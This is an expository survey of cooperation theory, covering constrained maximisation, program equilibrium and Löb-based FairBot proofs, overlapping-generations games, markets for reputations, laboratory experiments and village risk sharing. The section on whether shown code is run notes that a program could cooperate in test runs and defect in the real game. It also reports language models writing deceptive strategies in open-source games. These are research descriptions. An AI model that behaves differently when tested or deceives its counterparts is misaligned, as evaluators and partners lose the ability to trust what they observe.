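Gauthier eventually stopped defining rationality as maximising. According to Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, he came to think that a theory of rational interaction should prescribe strategies that together leave everyone better off than best replies would. On that view, cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is rational. But this gives an agent who cares only about its own expected payoff no new reason to cooperate, and Gauthier had originally set out to persuade that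 kind of agent.

Constrained maximisers may also fail to cooperate with each other. Suppose Bill and Rose are both transparent constrained maximisers, so each will cooperate if they expect the other to. Mintoff points out that nothing here gives either of them that expectation, so each may wait for the other. Defining constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with other constrained maximisers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second.

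Mintoff and Franssen also question the fixed share r. If everyone chooses a disposition strategically, each person's choice should depend on what the others are likely to choose. Franssen suggests that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single rational agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

Gauthier thought constrained maximisers should also refuse unfair deals, because accepting them encourages others to demand too much. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman that people who accept unfair deals can free-ride on those who refuse, gaining extra partners while others deter greed. Koons proposes refusing to deal with the free-riders too, and with anyone who deals with them, and so on. In his three-player example, everyone gets 5 if all follow this rule, and a player who starts accepting unfair deals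 drops to 0 instead of keeping the 5, as they would under Gauthier's simpler rule.

### Programs that read each other's code

Whether it is rational to keep a disposition matters less if the agent can't change it. Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a computer program to play the cap game for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Their only decision is which program to submit, and an ordinary maximiser can make it.

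In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for an equilibrium in this choice of programs. IsMeBot, the simplest example in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 each. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's copy defects and he gets at most 1. Tennenholtz also proved a counterpart of the folk theorem, so programs can support many other outcomes in a single round, including very unequal ones.

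IsMeBot is brittle because it checks the other program's text, not its behaviour. If Bill's programmer adds a comment, which the computer ignores, both programs defect. Two people who want to cooperate must therefore agree on the exact code beforehand.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson dealt with such loops by building approximate versions of constrained maximisation that can cooperate with their own copies, though they still fail to produce a move against some opponents.

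### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) avoids the loop by having programs reason about each other instead of running each other. Its FairBot program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Otherwise, it defects.

Two FairBots seem to face the same deadlock as Mintoff's constrained maximisers, since each cooperates only if the other provably does. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they in fact cooperate. It concerns formal systems strong enough to prove ordinary facts of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The argument for cooperation goes as follows:

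1. Let P be the statement that Bill's and Rose's FairBots cooperate with each other.
2. If there were a proof of P, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, and P would be true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 from the programs' code. It therefore proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
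5. Each program finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The fourth step can look like a trick, because step 3 shows only what would happen if a proof existed. Löb's proof justifies the step with a statement L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct statements that refer to themselves in this way. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, and by step 3, P is then true. This shows that if L has a proof, P is true, which is exactly what L means. The system has therefore proved L, and P follows.

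Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs in comments or programming style, as long as the formal system can prove what each program does. No program can exploit a FairBot if the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes that condition in its own derivation of the result. A program that defects against FairBot gets 1, and one that provably cooperates gets 3, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

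Reversing FairBot's default gives a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This program sounds friendlier, but two copies of it will defect against each other. The same argument applies, with P as the statement that both defect. A proof of P would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell drew attention to surprises of this kind in 2022.

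FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, though it could get 4 by exploiting them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against unconditional cooperators. It therefore earns more than FairBot against them, just as Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" earns more than constrained maximisation. Whether this is an improvement depends on one's view of exploiting harmless agents.

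### Proofs of limited length

FairBot has infinitely many possible proofs to search. If it checked them one at a time against a defector, it would never finish, because it would neither find a proof nor run out of candidates. Critch asked what happens when the program stops after checking every proof of up to k characters.

When proofs are limited to k characters, cooperation is no longer obvious. To prove that Rose's program cooperates, Bill's program must prove that hers finds a short enough proof. A proof that followed her program's search step by step would be far longer than k characters. Löb's argument avoids following the search, but one of its steps turns a proof of a statement into a proof that the first proof exists. The new proof may be longer, and the whole argument still has to fit within the limit.

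Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that works for large enough k, mainly because a proof can refer to k by writing out its digits, and the number of digits grows much more slowly than k. Verifying a proof must not lengthen it too quickly, and the reasoning must hold for all large values of k, not just one. Each program's limit must also leave room for the length of the other's code. Under these conditions, two programs with different code and different limits cooperate once both limits pass some threshold.

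Below the threshold, these programs may run out of computation and defect. Limited computation can therefore prevent cooperation in a single round, even though having too few states could keep a small machine from betraying its partner in the last round of the repeated game.

A finite search can still be too long to finish. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters, and a useful proof about a real program would be much longer than 100 characters. The theorem shows that a short enough proof exists, but a practical agent would need a far better way to find it than checking every string.

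### Simulation that usually stops

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) returns to the simpler idea of running the other program and ends the loop with a small random chance of cooperating outright. If that chance is 5%, then the other 95% of the time the program simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response.

When two of these programs meet, Bill's may run Rose's, which may run Bill's again, and so on. At each level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running anything. The chain lasts 20 levels on average and exceeds 100 less than 1% of the time. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, and each program above copies the one below it, so Bill and Rose both cooperate and get 3 each.

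If Bill submits a program that always defects, Rose's program still cooperates 5% of the time, so he averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, well below 3. With these payoffs, he would gain by defecting only if her program cooperated outright more than two-thirds of the time. Ending the loop this way lowers Rose's average against a defector from 1 to 0.95. She needs enough computing power to run the other program, but no proofs.

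Oesterheld later showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that this program also cooperates with a proof-based FairBot, and that the two programs form an equilibrium. Bill and Rose therefore don't have to agree in advance on how to read each other.

### Whether the code shown is the code run

All these results assume that each program sees the code its opponent will actually run. A person has no source code. A company or a government can publish its rules, but the rules rarely settle every decision. A neural network can be copied and run, which is enough for Oesterheld's method, but it may be too hard to prove what it will do from its code and weights. Simulation can also fail in practice, because a program that could tell a test run from the real game could cooperate in the test and defect in the game.

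Reading Bill's code doesn't help Rose if he can replace it afterwards without being caught. Suppose an inspection catches the switch with probability c, in which case both defect. Switching then gets Bill 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c on average, compared with 3 for leaving the program alone, so the inspection has to catch at least one switch in three to remove his incentive to switch. That is a modest requirement, but if no inspection is possible, both players are back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The risk of a switch is Macintosh's compliance problem again, except that outsiders can sometimes lock a program in place, which is harder to do with a person's intentions.

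Language models can both read and write programs, so researchers have begun to use them as players in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies in other players' code. They also had models submit programs in two-player games and in evolutionary games, where more successful strategies spread through the population. Over repeated games, the models adapted the mechanisms in their programs, and some pairs reached approximate program equilibria.

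The strategies that emerged included cooperative, purely payoff-maximising and deceptive ones. The deceptive programs matter for the theory because FairBot's safety depends on proof, and a player who only reads the code and judges it can be wrong. Gauthier's p and q therefore apply again. Better readers raise p and better deceivers raise q, so an improvement in a model's programming skill may raise both.

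### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might also learn about others by learning about itself. If Bill and Rose think the same way, Bill's choice is evidence of what Rose will choose. Let s be the chance that their choices match, whichever choice Bill makes. If he cooperates, he expects a payoff of 3s. If he defects, he expects 4(1 − s) + s = 4 − 3s. Cooperating looks better when s > 2/3.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Bill's choice doesn't cause Rose's, so the usual argument for defecting still applies. Someone who counts only the effects of an action will therefore defect even against an exact replica, while someone who treats the action as evidence of what the replica will do will cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders, despite increasingly careful formal versions of the arguments.

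Meulemans and colleagues build this kind of self-knowledge into a theory of learning in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). They start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it predicts, which causes problems when that world contains other learners, because they and the agent form beliefs about each other at the same time.

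In the new framework, agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. They are uncertain about themselves and must learn what they are like as part of learning about the world. Such an agent can reason about others that run similar algorithms, which allows some forms of cooperation that agents who treat themselves as separate from the world can't reach. Meulemans and colleagues show that idealised versions of these agents can form consistent predictions of each other, including what each thinks the other thinks, and so on without end.

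These agents need reason to believe that they are alike, but they don't need to see each other's source code. The idealised versions also start from a Solomonoff prior, which assigns a probability to every computable explanation of what they observe and favours simpler ones. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so practical agents would have to approximate it. In the cap game, a reasoner of this kind would stop cooperating if prediction errors pushed s below two-thirds.

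## Short-lived members of a lasting group

When Bill and Rose play a fixed number of rounds, they reach the last one together, and neither then has a reason to cooperate. Members of a village, a firm or a parliament rarely all leave at once. Each may know exactly when they will leave, but the group may have no known end. Game theorists study such groups with overlapping-generations games, in which members of different ages play together and newcomers replace those who leave.

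A group has ten members, who each serve ten rounds. After every round, one member leaves and a newcomer joins, so there is always one member in their first round, one in their second, and so on up to the tenth. In every round, each member either works or shirks. Working lowers the worker's payoff by 4 and raises every member's payoff, including the worker's, by 1. A member who works is therefore 3 worse off than if they had shirked, whatever the others do, yet if all ten worked, they would get 10 − 4 = 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

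If all ten joined together and left together, backward induction would apply and nobody would ever work. With staggered departures, they can follow a custom in which everyone works except the oldest member, and if anyone else ever shirks, all of them stop working for good. Nine members work in each round, so each worker gets 9 − 4 = 5 and the oldest gets 9.

A member in the ninth round has the least to lose by breaking the custom. Working brings 5 now and 9 in the tenth round, a total of 14. Shirking brings 8 now, from the other eight workers, and nothing afterwards. The member therefore works, and so do all the younger ones, who have more to lose. In the tenth round, a member would get 6 by working and 9 by shirking, and no punishment can follow, so members aren't expected to work in that round. The threat to stop working if someone breaks the custom is credible, because anyone who works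 alone loses 3.

Each member gets 54 over ten rounds, compared with 60 if everyone always worked, because each member does not work in the last round of life. The backward reasoning stops at that round because the retiring member's final payoff comes from nine people who are not in their own last round. They can withhold that payoff, so the member has a reason to work in round nine.

Faster turnover costs more. The group below always has ten members, and all of them work except in their final round.

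| Rounds each member serves | Members who leave each round | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

### How long each member works

The group can sustain at most nine rounds of work from each member, but any smaller number is also an equilibrium. This follows from a general model in Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking*, which calls such customs "seniority equilibria". If members work for only their first three rounds, for example, three people work at any time. Each member gets 3 − 4 = −1 a round while working, then 3 a round for the remaining seven rounds, for a total of 18. Newcomers work at a loss in return for benefits later without working, as in a pension scheme where today's workers pay today's pensioners.

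The cost of work limits how many rounds of work the group can ask of each member. In the ten-member example, nine rounds are possible if the cost is below about 9.1. At a cost of 9.5, members will work for two rounds at most, and above 10 they will not work at all.

Dickson and Shepsle credit Jacques Cremer with the first proof for the case where even the workers receive a net benefit in every round. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) applies the idea to careers and shows that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best. A group could instead let newcomers rest before they start work, or allow breaks in mid-career. Dickson and Shepsle show that for any equilibrium with a rest at the start, some seniority rule makes everyone better off over a lifetime. Mid-career breaks require good records to distinguish members on leave from shirkers.

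Members of different ages may want different rules. Suppose they vote on the number of working rounds, and each cares only about the rounds they have left. Requiring one more round of work from everybody gives a member 1 extra point in each remaining round, but takes away 4 points if that member still has to do the extra work. Newcomers therefore want nine rounds of work, and so does the oldest member, who has finished working. Members in rounds 8 and 9 would prefer to stop at once, but the others outvote them. If a round of work took away 7 points instead of 4, members in rounds 5 to 9 would win a vote, by five to four, to cut the requirement from nine rounds to eight.

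### One move in a lifetime

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1975 that a player who acts only once can have a selfish reason to help someone who will never repay it. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, describe his "pension game". Players form an endless line, and each decides whether to support the player just before them. Their own payoff then depends on what the next player does:

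| | Next player gives | Next player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives** | 50 | 15 |
| **Player keeps** | 70 | 30 |

A player gets at least 15 more by keeping than by giving if the next player's choice is independent of theirs. But if each player gives only when everyone earlier in the line gave, a player who gives gets 50 and one who keeps gets 30, so everyone gives.

David Salant, Michihiro Kandori and Lones Smith extended such results to folk theorems. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved that players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. Smith (1992) proved further versions in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*. Kandori's theorem covers the plain prisoner's dilemma because, unlike Benoit and Krishna's theorem for games with a known end, it does not require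 the single game to have a second equilibrium.

Suppose every trader lives for 20 rounds, spending the first ten with an older partner and the last ten with a younger one. Partners swap caps for their first nine rounds together. In the tenth, the younger trader gives a cap and the older one, who is about to leave, keeps both. Any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection.

One round before leaving, the older trader can get 3 + 4 = 7 points by continuing to cooperate or 4 + 1 = 5 by betraying early, and so continues. In the farewell round, the younger trader gives up 1 point by handing over a cap, but then gets 31 points over the next ten rounds instead of 10. Each trader gets 58 points over a lifetime, an average of 2.9 a round. In general, if partners overlap for n rounds, the average is 3 − 1/n. It is 2.5 for an overlap of two rounds and approaches 3 as the overlap gets longer.

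Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, uses farewell payments of the same kind to prove a more surprising result: if players discount the future, they can all do better than full cooperation. In the cap game, the older partner gives in almost every round and the younger in only one round in three, so the younger gets about 3⅔ and the older about 1. The older partner accepts this in return for a run of farewell payments shortly before leaving. If lives are long enough, the poor second half counts for very little at the start of life, so everyone's discounted average at that point is close to 3⅔. This arrangement favors the younger partner, the reverse of a seniority rule, and people in the second half might well want to change it.

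### What newcomers need to know

The farewell payment depends on a lasting record of past behavior that newcomers can see. The younger trader hands over a cap in the farewell round only because the next partner, who hasn't arrived yet, would otherwise refuse to cooperate. If newcomers learn nothing about the past, the younger trader can keep the cap without any later loss. The older trader foresees this and defects a round earlier, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier swap, back to the first.

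Knowing only the most recent events may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player in the pension game sees just the previous player's choice and is supposed to copy it. Giving still earns 50 and keeping 30, so a player whose predecessor gave will also give. If the predecessor kept, the rule requires the player to punish by keeping too. But punishing earns 30, while giving earns 50 because the successor will copy the gift, so nobody would punish. The successor could excuse the punishment only by knowing why the player kept, which requires seeing earlier choices.

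V. Bhaskar showed in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* that even mild limits on knowledge of the past make support between generations impossible unless players randomise. Suppose each player always gives after a gift and gives half the time after a refusal. Giving then earns 50, while keeping earns either 70 or 30 with equal probability, which also averages 50. Nobody can gain by breaking the rule, so everyone is willing to follow it, and everyone gives.

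However, Bhaskar found that this equilibrium unravels until nobody gives if each player's payoffs vary slightly at random, because players who are no longer exactly indifferent have no reason to base their choice on what their predecessor did. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that newcomers who see only recent history cannot sustain cooperation in certain classes of games.

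The group must also have no commonly known closing date, or its last members will shirk and the backward reasoning will start from them. An uncertain end does far less harm. In the ten-member example, the custom of working for nine rounds survives if the group always has at least a 3/8 chance of lasting another round. Members then have reason to work even if they expect the group to close within two rounds.

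### Selling a good name

In the ten-member group, the oldest member has no reason to work because nothing after their last round matters to them. A retiring shopkeeper still has a reason to work if they can sell the shop's good name.

The economist David Kreps put forward this idea in 1990 in *Corporate culture and economic theory*. The course notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010) outline a version in which a seller buys a name, trades under it and then sells it. The name keeps its price if the seller has not abused it and otherwise becomes worthless. The seller may be in business only briefly, but the name lasts, and customers can base their trust on its record.

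Suppose a trader does business for one round with the cap game's payoffs, and customers cooperate only with a trader whose name has a clean record. An honest trader buys such a name for a price P, earns 3 and resells the name for P on retiring. A cheat also pays P, but earns 4 and can't resell the name. **Honesty is more profitable if P is more than 1**, the gain from a single betrayal. Buying a name is also worthwhile, because a trader without one would earn only 1.

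This arrangement is as vulnerable to a known end as any other, because the last trader would have nobody to sell the name to.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) found that firms' names can keep their value even with a finite horizon if customers don't know which firms are good and can't see when a firm changes hands. A clean record is then evidence about the current owner, and anyone who buys the name benefits from that evidence. Bad firms want this benefit as much as good ones do, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

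In a later paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis let owners choose how hard to work. He concluded that young and old owners have equally strong incentives, because the young hope to use their reputations later and the old will sell theirs. But abler owners cannot outbid less able ones for a good name, so a high price doesn't show that the buyer is able. Tadelis also found that the market can collapse if changes of ownership become public, so customers can be better off not knowing who owns the shop.

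Later models disagree about how much secrecy matters. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, noted that customers often hear about changes of ownership, and found equilibria in which they still trust the name. Competent firms can then distinguish themselves by the names they buy. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Something to Prove*, studied partnerships, where the buyer is already inside the firm. Seniors with an established reputation can't convince clients that they will work hard if they work alone. Hiring juniors of uncertain ability gives them a reason to protect the firm's reputation, because they hope to sell the firm to those juniors. The juniors work hard to build their own reputations.

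Allowing names to be sold does not necessarily improve conduct. Filipovich (2000) studied economies with a finite number of overlapping generations and poorly informed buyers, and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found a different drawback in a model with no final period. When owners can sell trademarks, they receive the full value of their reputation when they retire but earn less from good performance while they are working. If they discount the future, this delay leaves all of them worse off.

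### Experiments with overlapping generations

Offerman and colleagues tested the pension game with 77 people at Tilburg University, paying them in Dutch guilders according to the payoffs above. They assigned participants to lines at random, and each made at most one choice. An endless line is impossible in a laboratory, so after every choice there was a 90% chance of another player. The last player got a fixed 40 guilders. Everyone could see all earlier choices in their line, so they had the complete record that the theory requires.

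Only 5 of 31 choices (16%) were to give. Participants had written down a complete strategy before playing, and 28 of the 39 in this group planned to keep regardless of what the others had done. Only two wrote anything like a trigger strategy.

A second group of 38 received instructions that included advice from an earlier participant, who recommended giving if everyone before had given and keeping otherwise, and explained why this was in each player's interest. Giving rose to 11 of 30 choices (37%), a difference of borderline statistical significance. Eight people adopted the recommended strategy, and another 12 wrote their own trigger-like strategies, which were usually more forgiving. But 16 still planned to keep unconditionally.

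With these payoffs, a player in an unbroken line should give if the chance that the next player will reward it is at least 3/7, or 43%, assuming that everyone else always keeps. About 53% of the second group had trigger-like strategies, so giving could have been a reasonable bet. But one refusal ends cooperation for everyone who follows the advice. With 42% of players certain to refuse, the chance that five players in a row include none of them is about 7%.

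Offerman and colleagues checked this by putting the submitted strategies into a million random sequences. Giving started at 37% in the advised group and soon dropped to 7%, below the steady 18% of the group without advice. Replacing the recommended strategy with tit-for-tat barely helped, because later players still copied the first refusal. A rule that excused players for punishing a refusal raised giving to 23%. But a player who never gave earned slightly more than one who followed that rule, with less risk.

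People in this experiment had one turn each, so they could not learn from practice. Offerman and colleagues doubt that practice would be realistic, since parents find out only once whether their children will support them in old age. In an earlier experiment by van der Heijden and colleagues, playing such games repeatedly did not increase cooperation.

*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tested the effect of staggered departures by comparing two-member organisations whose members left one at a time with others whose members left together. Newcomers to the staggered organisations responded to what had happened before they arrived, as the cooperative equilibrium requires, but this was not enough to raise cooperation much. The results gave "at best weak support" to the theory.

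*Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015) found a clearer effect of turnover. It used the same four-player public goods game that Teo gave to the Qwen models, but with 100 tokens per player in each period. Some groups stayed together for 12 periods. Others lasted 36 periods, with a new person replacing one member every three periods, and nobody played for more than 12.

| Share of tokens given | Fixed groups | Groups with turnover |
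|---|---|---|
| Each player's first period | 49% | 44% |
| Period 12 of the session | 5% | 26% |
| A player's own 12th and last period | 5% | 16% |

Giving declined in both kinds of group, but much more slowly in those with turnover. Members who were about to leave gave three times as much as people at the end of a fixed group. By period 36, when everyone was leaving at once, giving had fallen to 11%, not significantly different from giving in the fixed groups.

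This differed from the equilibrium that Cremer and Kandori describe. The number of periods was finite and known, so in theory selfish players should have given nothing in either treatment. Newcomers were told nothing about the group's past, so threats could not have relied on their knowing it. They arrived expecting members to give about half their tokens, however long the session had been running, and gave generously themselves. Duffy and Lafky think the older members may have been returning that generosity, since players' contributions followed what the rest of the group had given in the previous two periods.

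In that case, newcomers helped because they did not know how far giving had fallen, whereas the folk theorems need them to know the group's history. Which parts of its history a group passes on may therefore matter as much as how much it passes on. Lubell, Hillis and McCabe (2019), in *Breeding Cooperation*, ran a public goods game over several laboratory generations and found that they could "breed" cooperation by selecting what later generations were exposed to.

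## Farmers who cannot control the harvest

So far, what Bill and Rose received has depended on their own choices. Suppose instead that they are neighbouring farmers whose harvests depend on the weather. Each year a coin flip decides which of them harvests 16 sacks of grain and which harvests 4. The grain won't keep until the next year. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of sacks they consume, so every extra sack adds less than the one before.

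A farmer alone gets a satisfaction of 4 in good years and 2 in bad years, an average of 3. If the two farmers always split the 20 sacks equally, each has 10 and gets √10, or about 3.16, every year. A lone farmer would need 9 sacks every year to get a satisfaction of 3, so sharing is worth an extra sack a year to each of them, although they grow no more grain. Sharing helps because the six sacks the lucky farmer hands over add 1.16 to the unlucky farmer's satisfaction and take only 0.84 from the lucky farmer's. If both farmers could guarantee themselves 10 sacks a year, they would have nothing to gain by sharing.

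Economists call this mutual insurance. *Risk Pooling, Commitment and Information* (Barr, 2003) cites an estimate from 2000 that over four-fifths of the world's people had no formal insurance against such losses. Many rely on neighbours who have no legal duty to help.

### What the lucky farmer will give

The unlucky farmer is always happy to share. The lucky one could keep all 16 sacks, so suppose that anyone who does this never receives help again. If Bill is lucky this year, sharing gives him √10 every year, while keeping everything gives him 4 now and an average of 3 from then on. He shares if:

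√10/(1−d) ≥ 4 + 3d/(1−d)

Multiplying by 1−d gives √10 ≥ 4 − d, so **equal sharing requires d ≥ 4 − √10, or about 0.84**. The cap game's trigger strategy needed a d of only 1/3. Insurance is harder to sustain because Bill gains 0.84 by keeping his grain and loses only 0.16 a year afterwards.

Smaller gifts require less patience. A farmer with 16 sacks loses about 1/8 of a point by giving the first one, and a farmer with 4 gains about 1/4 by receiving it. Bill is equally likely to be the giver or the receiver in each later year, so an agreement to give a small amount gains him on average ½ × (1/4 − 1/8) = 1/16 of a point per sack each year. The agreement is worth keeping if d/(1−d) × 1/16 ≥ 1/8, which means **d ≥ 2/3**. Below that, the lucky farmer won't give anything.

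Between the two thresholds, the best arrangement is the largest gift that the lucky farmer would rather make than lose the insurance:

| Discount factor d | Lucky farmer consumes | Unlucky farmer consumes | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 or less | 16 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 0.70 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 3.06 |
| 0.75 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 3.12 |
| 0.80 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3.15 |
| 0.84 or more | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |

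Partial sharing brings most of the benefit of equal sharing, because the first sacks matter most to a hungry household. At d = 0.75, the farmers get almost three-quarters of the gain. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) works out the best arrangement of this kind for two self-interested households that cannot enforce a contract.

The farmers gain from sharing because their harvests differ, but unpredictability gives the lucky one less reason to share. If the good harvest alternated between them, the lucky farmer would know to expect a poor one next year. Equal sharing would then need a discount factor of only 0.72, and some sharing would be possible from 0.5 upwards.

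### Gifts that work like loans

In Coate and Ravallion's model, a gift depends only on this year's harvests. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) showed that households can do better by also taking past gifts into account.

In one example, each of two households has a 10% chance every year of losing half its harvest, and satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption. If a normal harvest is 100, full insurance requires the lucky household to give 25 when only the other has a bad year. With a discount factor of 0.95, it will give only about 16 if it expects nothing back except similar help in future.

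It will give 23.5 if the other household then pays back 2 in every year when both have normal harvests, and 1 when both have bad ones. These payments continue until only one household has a bad harvest again. That household then receives 23.5 and starts making repayments, and the two cancel all earlier debts. Economists call this "quasi-credit" because it resembles a loan but has no written contract, collateral or fixed date for settling the debt.

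Ligon and colleagues found that in every efficient arrangement, the households keep the ratio of their marginal utilities (the value to each of a little more grain) the same as last year, unless one of them would then prefer to leave. If so, they change the ratio by just enough to make that household stay. The household with the worse harvest sometimes gives grain to the one with the better harvest, because the repayment it owes can exceed the insurance it is due. In the coin-flip example, the harvests are never equal, so no year is convenient for repayment, and the simple gifts in the table are the best arrangement.

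According to Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), efficient sharing eventually becomes complete if people are patient enough, and otherwise stays incomplete. Suppose that d = 0.9 and the farmers begin with a deal that gives Bill 11 sacks and Rose 9 every year. The first time Rose has the good harvest, she would do better to leave, so they raise her share to 9.61 sacks. This is just enough to make her stay, and neither farmer has a reason to change the deal again. They are then fully insured, though Bill still gets slightly more than Rose.

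Social pressure can make up for a lack of patience. At d = 0.8, the farmers would share equally if anyone who refused to share lost as little as 0.19 points, once, through the village's disapproval. Such a penalty also applies in a farmer's last year, when the threat of losing future help no longer works. Ligon and colleagues point out that sharing can survive a known end if people face penalties like this. Their model has no last year, because they treat a household as continuing through its children.

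### Three villages in India

Ligon and colleagues tested the theory with six years of records on 106 households in the villages of Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, from the late 1970s and early 1980s. If villagers shared all their risks, a household's share of the village's consumption would stay the same when its share of the village's income changed. Without any sharing or saving, the two shares would change by the same amount. On average, a household's consumption share changed by 28% of the change in its income share in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara.

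They then compared what each model predicted with what households actually consumed. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and actual consumption rose and fell together perfectly:

| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full sharing | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Gifts only | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Gifts with repayments | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

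The models in which households can walk away fit best. Allowing for repayments adds little by this measure, and the version with repayments could not match both inequality and the response of consumption to income. When Ligon and colleagues fitted it to changes in consumption shares, it predicted responses to income of about 12.5–13% in all three villages, which is close to the actual figure in two of them but less than half of it in Aurepalle. It also predicted too much inequality. When they fitted it to the level of consumption, the distribution was more realistic, but consumption hardly responded to income.

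The estimated discount factors ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the village and the method, and the penalties for breaking an agreement ranged from almost nothing to a fifth of a household's consumption every year. The data therefore don't show whether people kept their agreements for fear of losing future help or for fear of disapproval. The model also leaves out saving, although recorded income was higher than consumption in every village and every year, so some of the stability in consumption may have come from households' own reserves.

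*Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds that consumption does not respond more strongly to gains in income than to losses, contrary to what the model predicts for a group as large as a village. The model predicts a stronger response to gains because a household usually threatens to leave after a good harvest, and the others must then let it consume more to keep it. The model's prediction fits the data if people share within much smaller groups. Barr's field experiment also suggests that people share risk with particular partners rather than whole villages. Participants chose whom to pool risks with, and in four of the five villages where Barr could make the comparison, these choices matched their real-life networks to a significant degree.

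### Protection that weakens sharing

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard wrote that "it is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous". Fafchamps, who quotes the remark, argues that mutual aid tends to emerge where people could not count on surviving without it. The theory explains this pattern by self-interest, since people who can cope alone lose less if their neighbours stop helping them.

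Extra protection can even leave the farmers worse off. Suppose that d = 0.84, so that Bill and Rose share equally, and the government introduces a compulsory scheme that takes 2 sacks from the lucky farmer each year and gives them to the unlucky one. Without any private sharing, they would now have 14 and 6. Losing a neighbour's help would now do less harm, so the lucky farmer is no longer willing to share equally. The best split they can sustain is about 12.2 and 7.8. Average satisfaction falls from 3.16 to 3.14 because the scheme adds less insurance than it displaces.

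A scheme that moved 6 sacks would replace private sharing entirely, but it would only bring the farmers' average satisfaction back to 3.16. Public insurance does help farmers who are too impatient to share on their own. If d were below 2/3, the 2-sack scheme would raise theirs from 3.00 to 3.10. Ligon and colleagues report that Attanasio and Ríos-Rull likewise found that public insurance against shocks affecting everyone could raise or lower welfare.

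Who controls the protection also matters. *Sharing Risk to Avoid Tragedy* uses data from three Indian villages to study irrigation, which protects against drought. Irrigation and mutual insurance strengthen each other if the villagers can decide who has access to the water, but irrigation crowds out mutual insurance if nobody can be excluded, as with government-managed irrigation.

### Kant's argument from mutual aid

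In 1785 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that people have a duty to help others at least sometimes. His test was whether a person could rationally will that everyone follow the same principle. Kant thought that a world where nobody helped anyone could exist, but that no rational person could will it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives a common interpretation of why. Human beings have limited physical and mental powers, so whatever their goals, they will sometimes need help. They therefore have reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help.

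Before the coin flip, Bill has this reason to prefer a world with sharing. But wanting such a world doesn't give a selfish Bill a reason to share once he has won the flip. In the insurance models, the threat of punishment gives him one, but it fails if he is impatient or about to retire. Kant instead requires him to ask what he could will for everyone, including himself. Bill may not then make an exception for himself because he was lucky this year, even if nobody could punish him.

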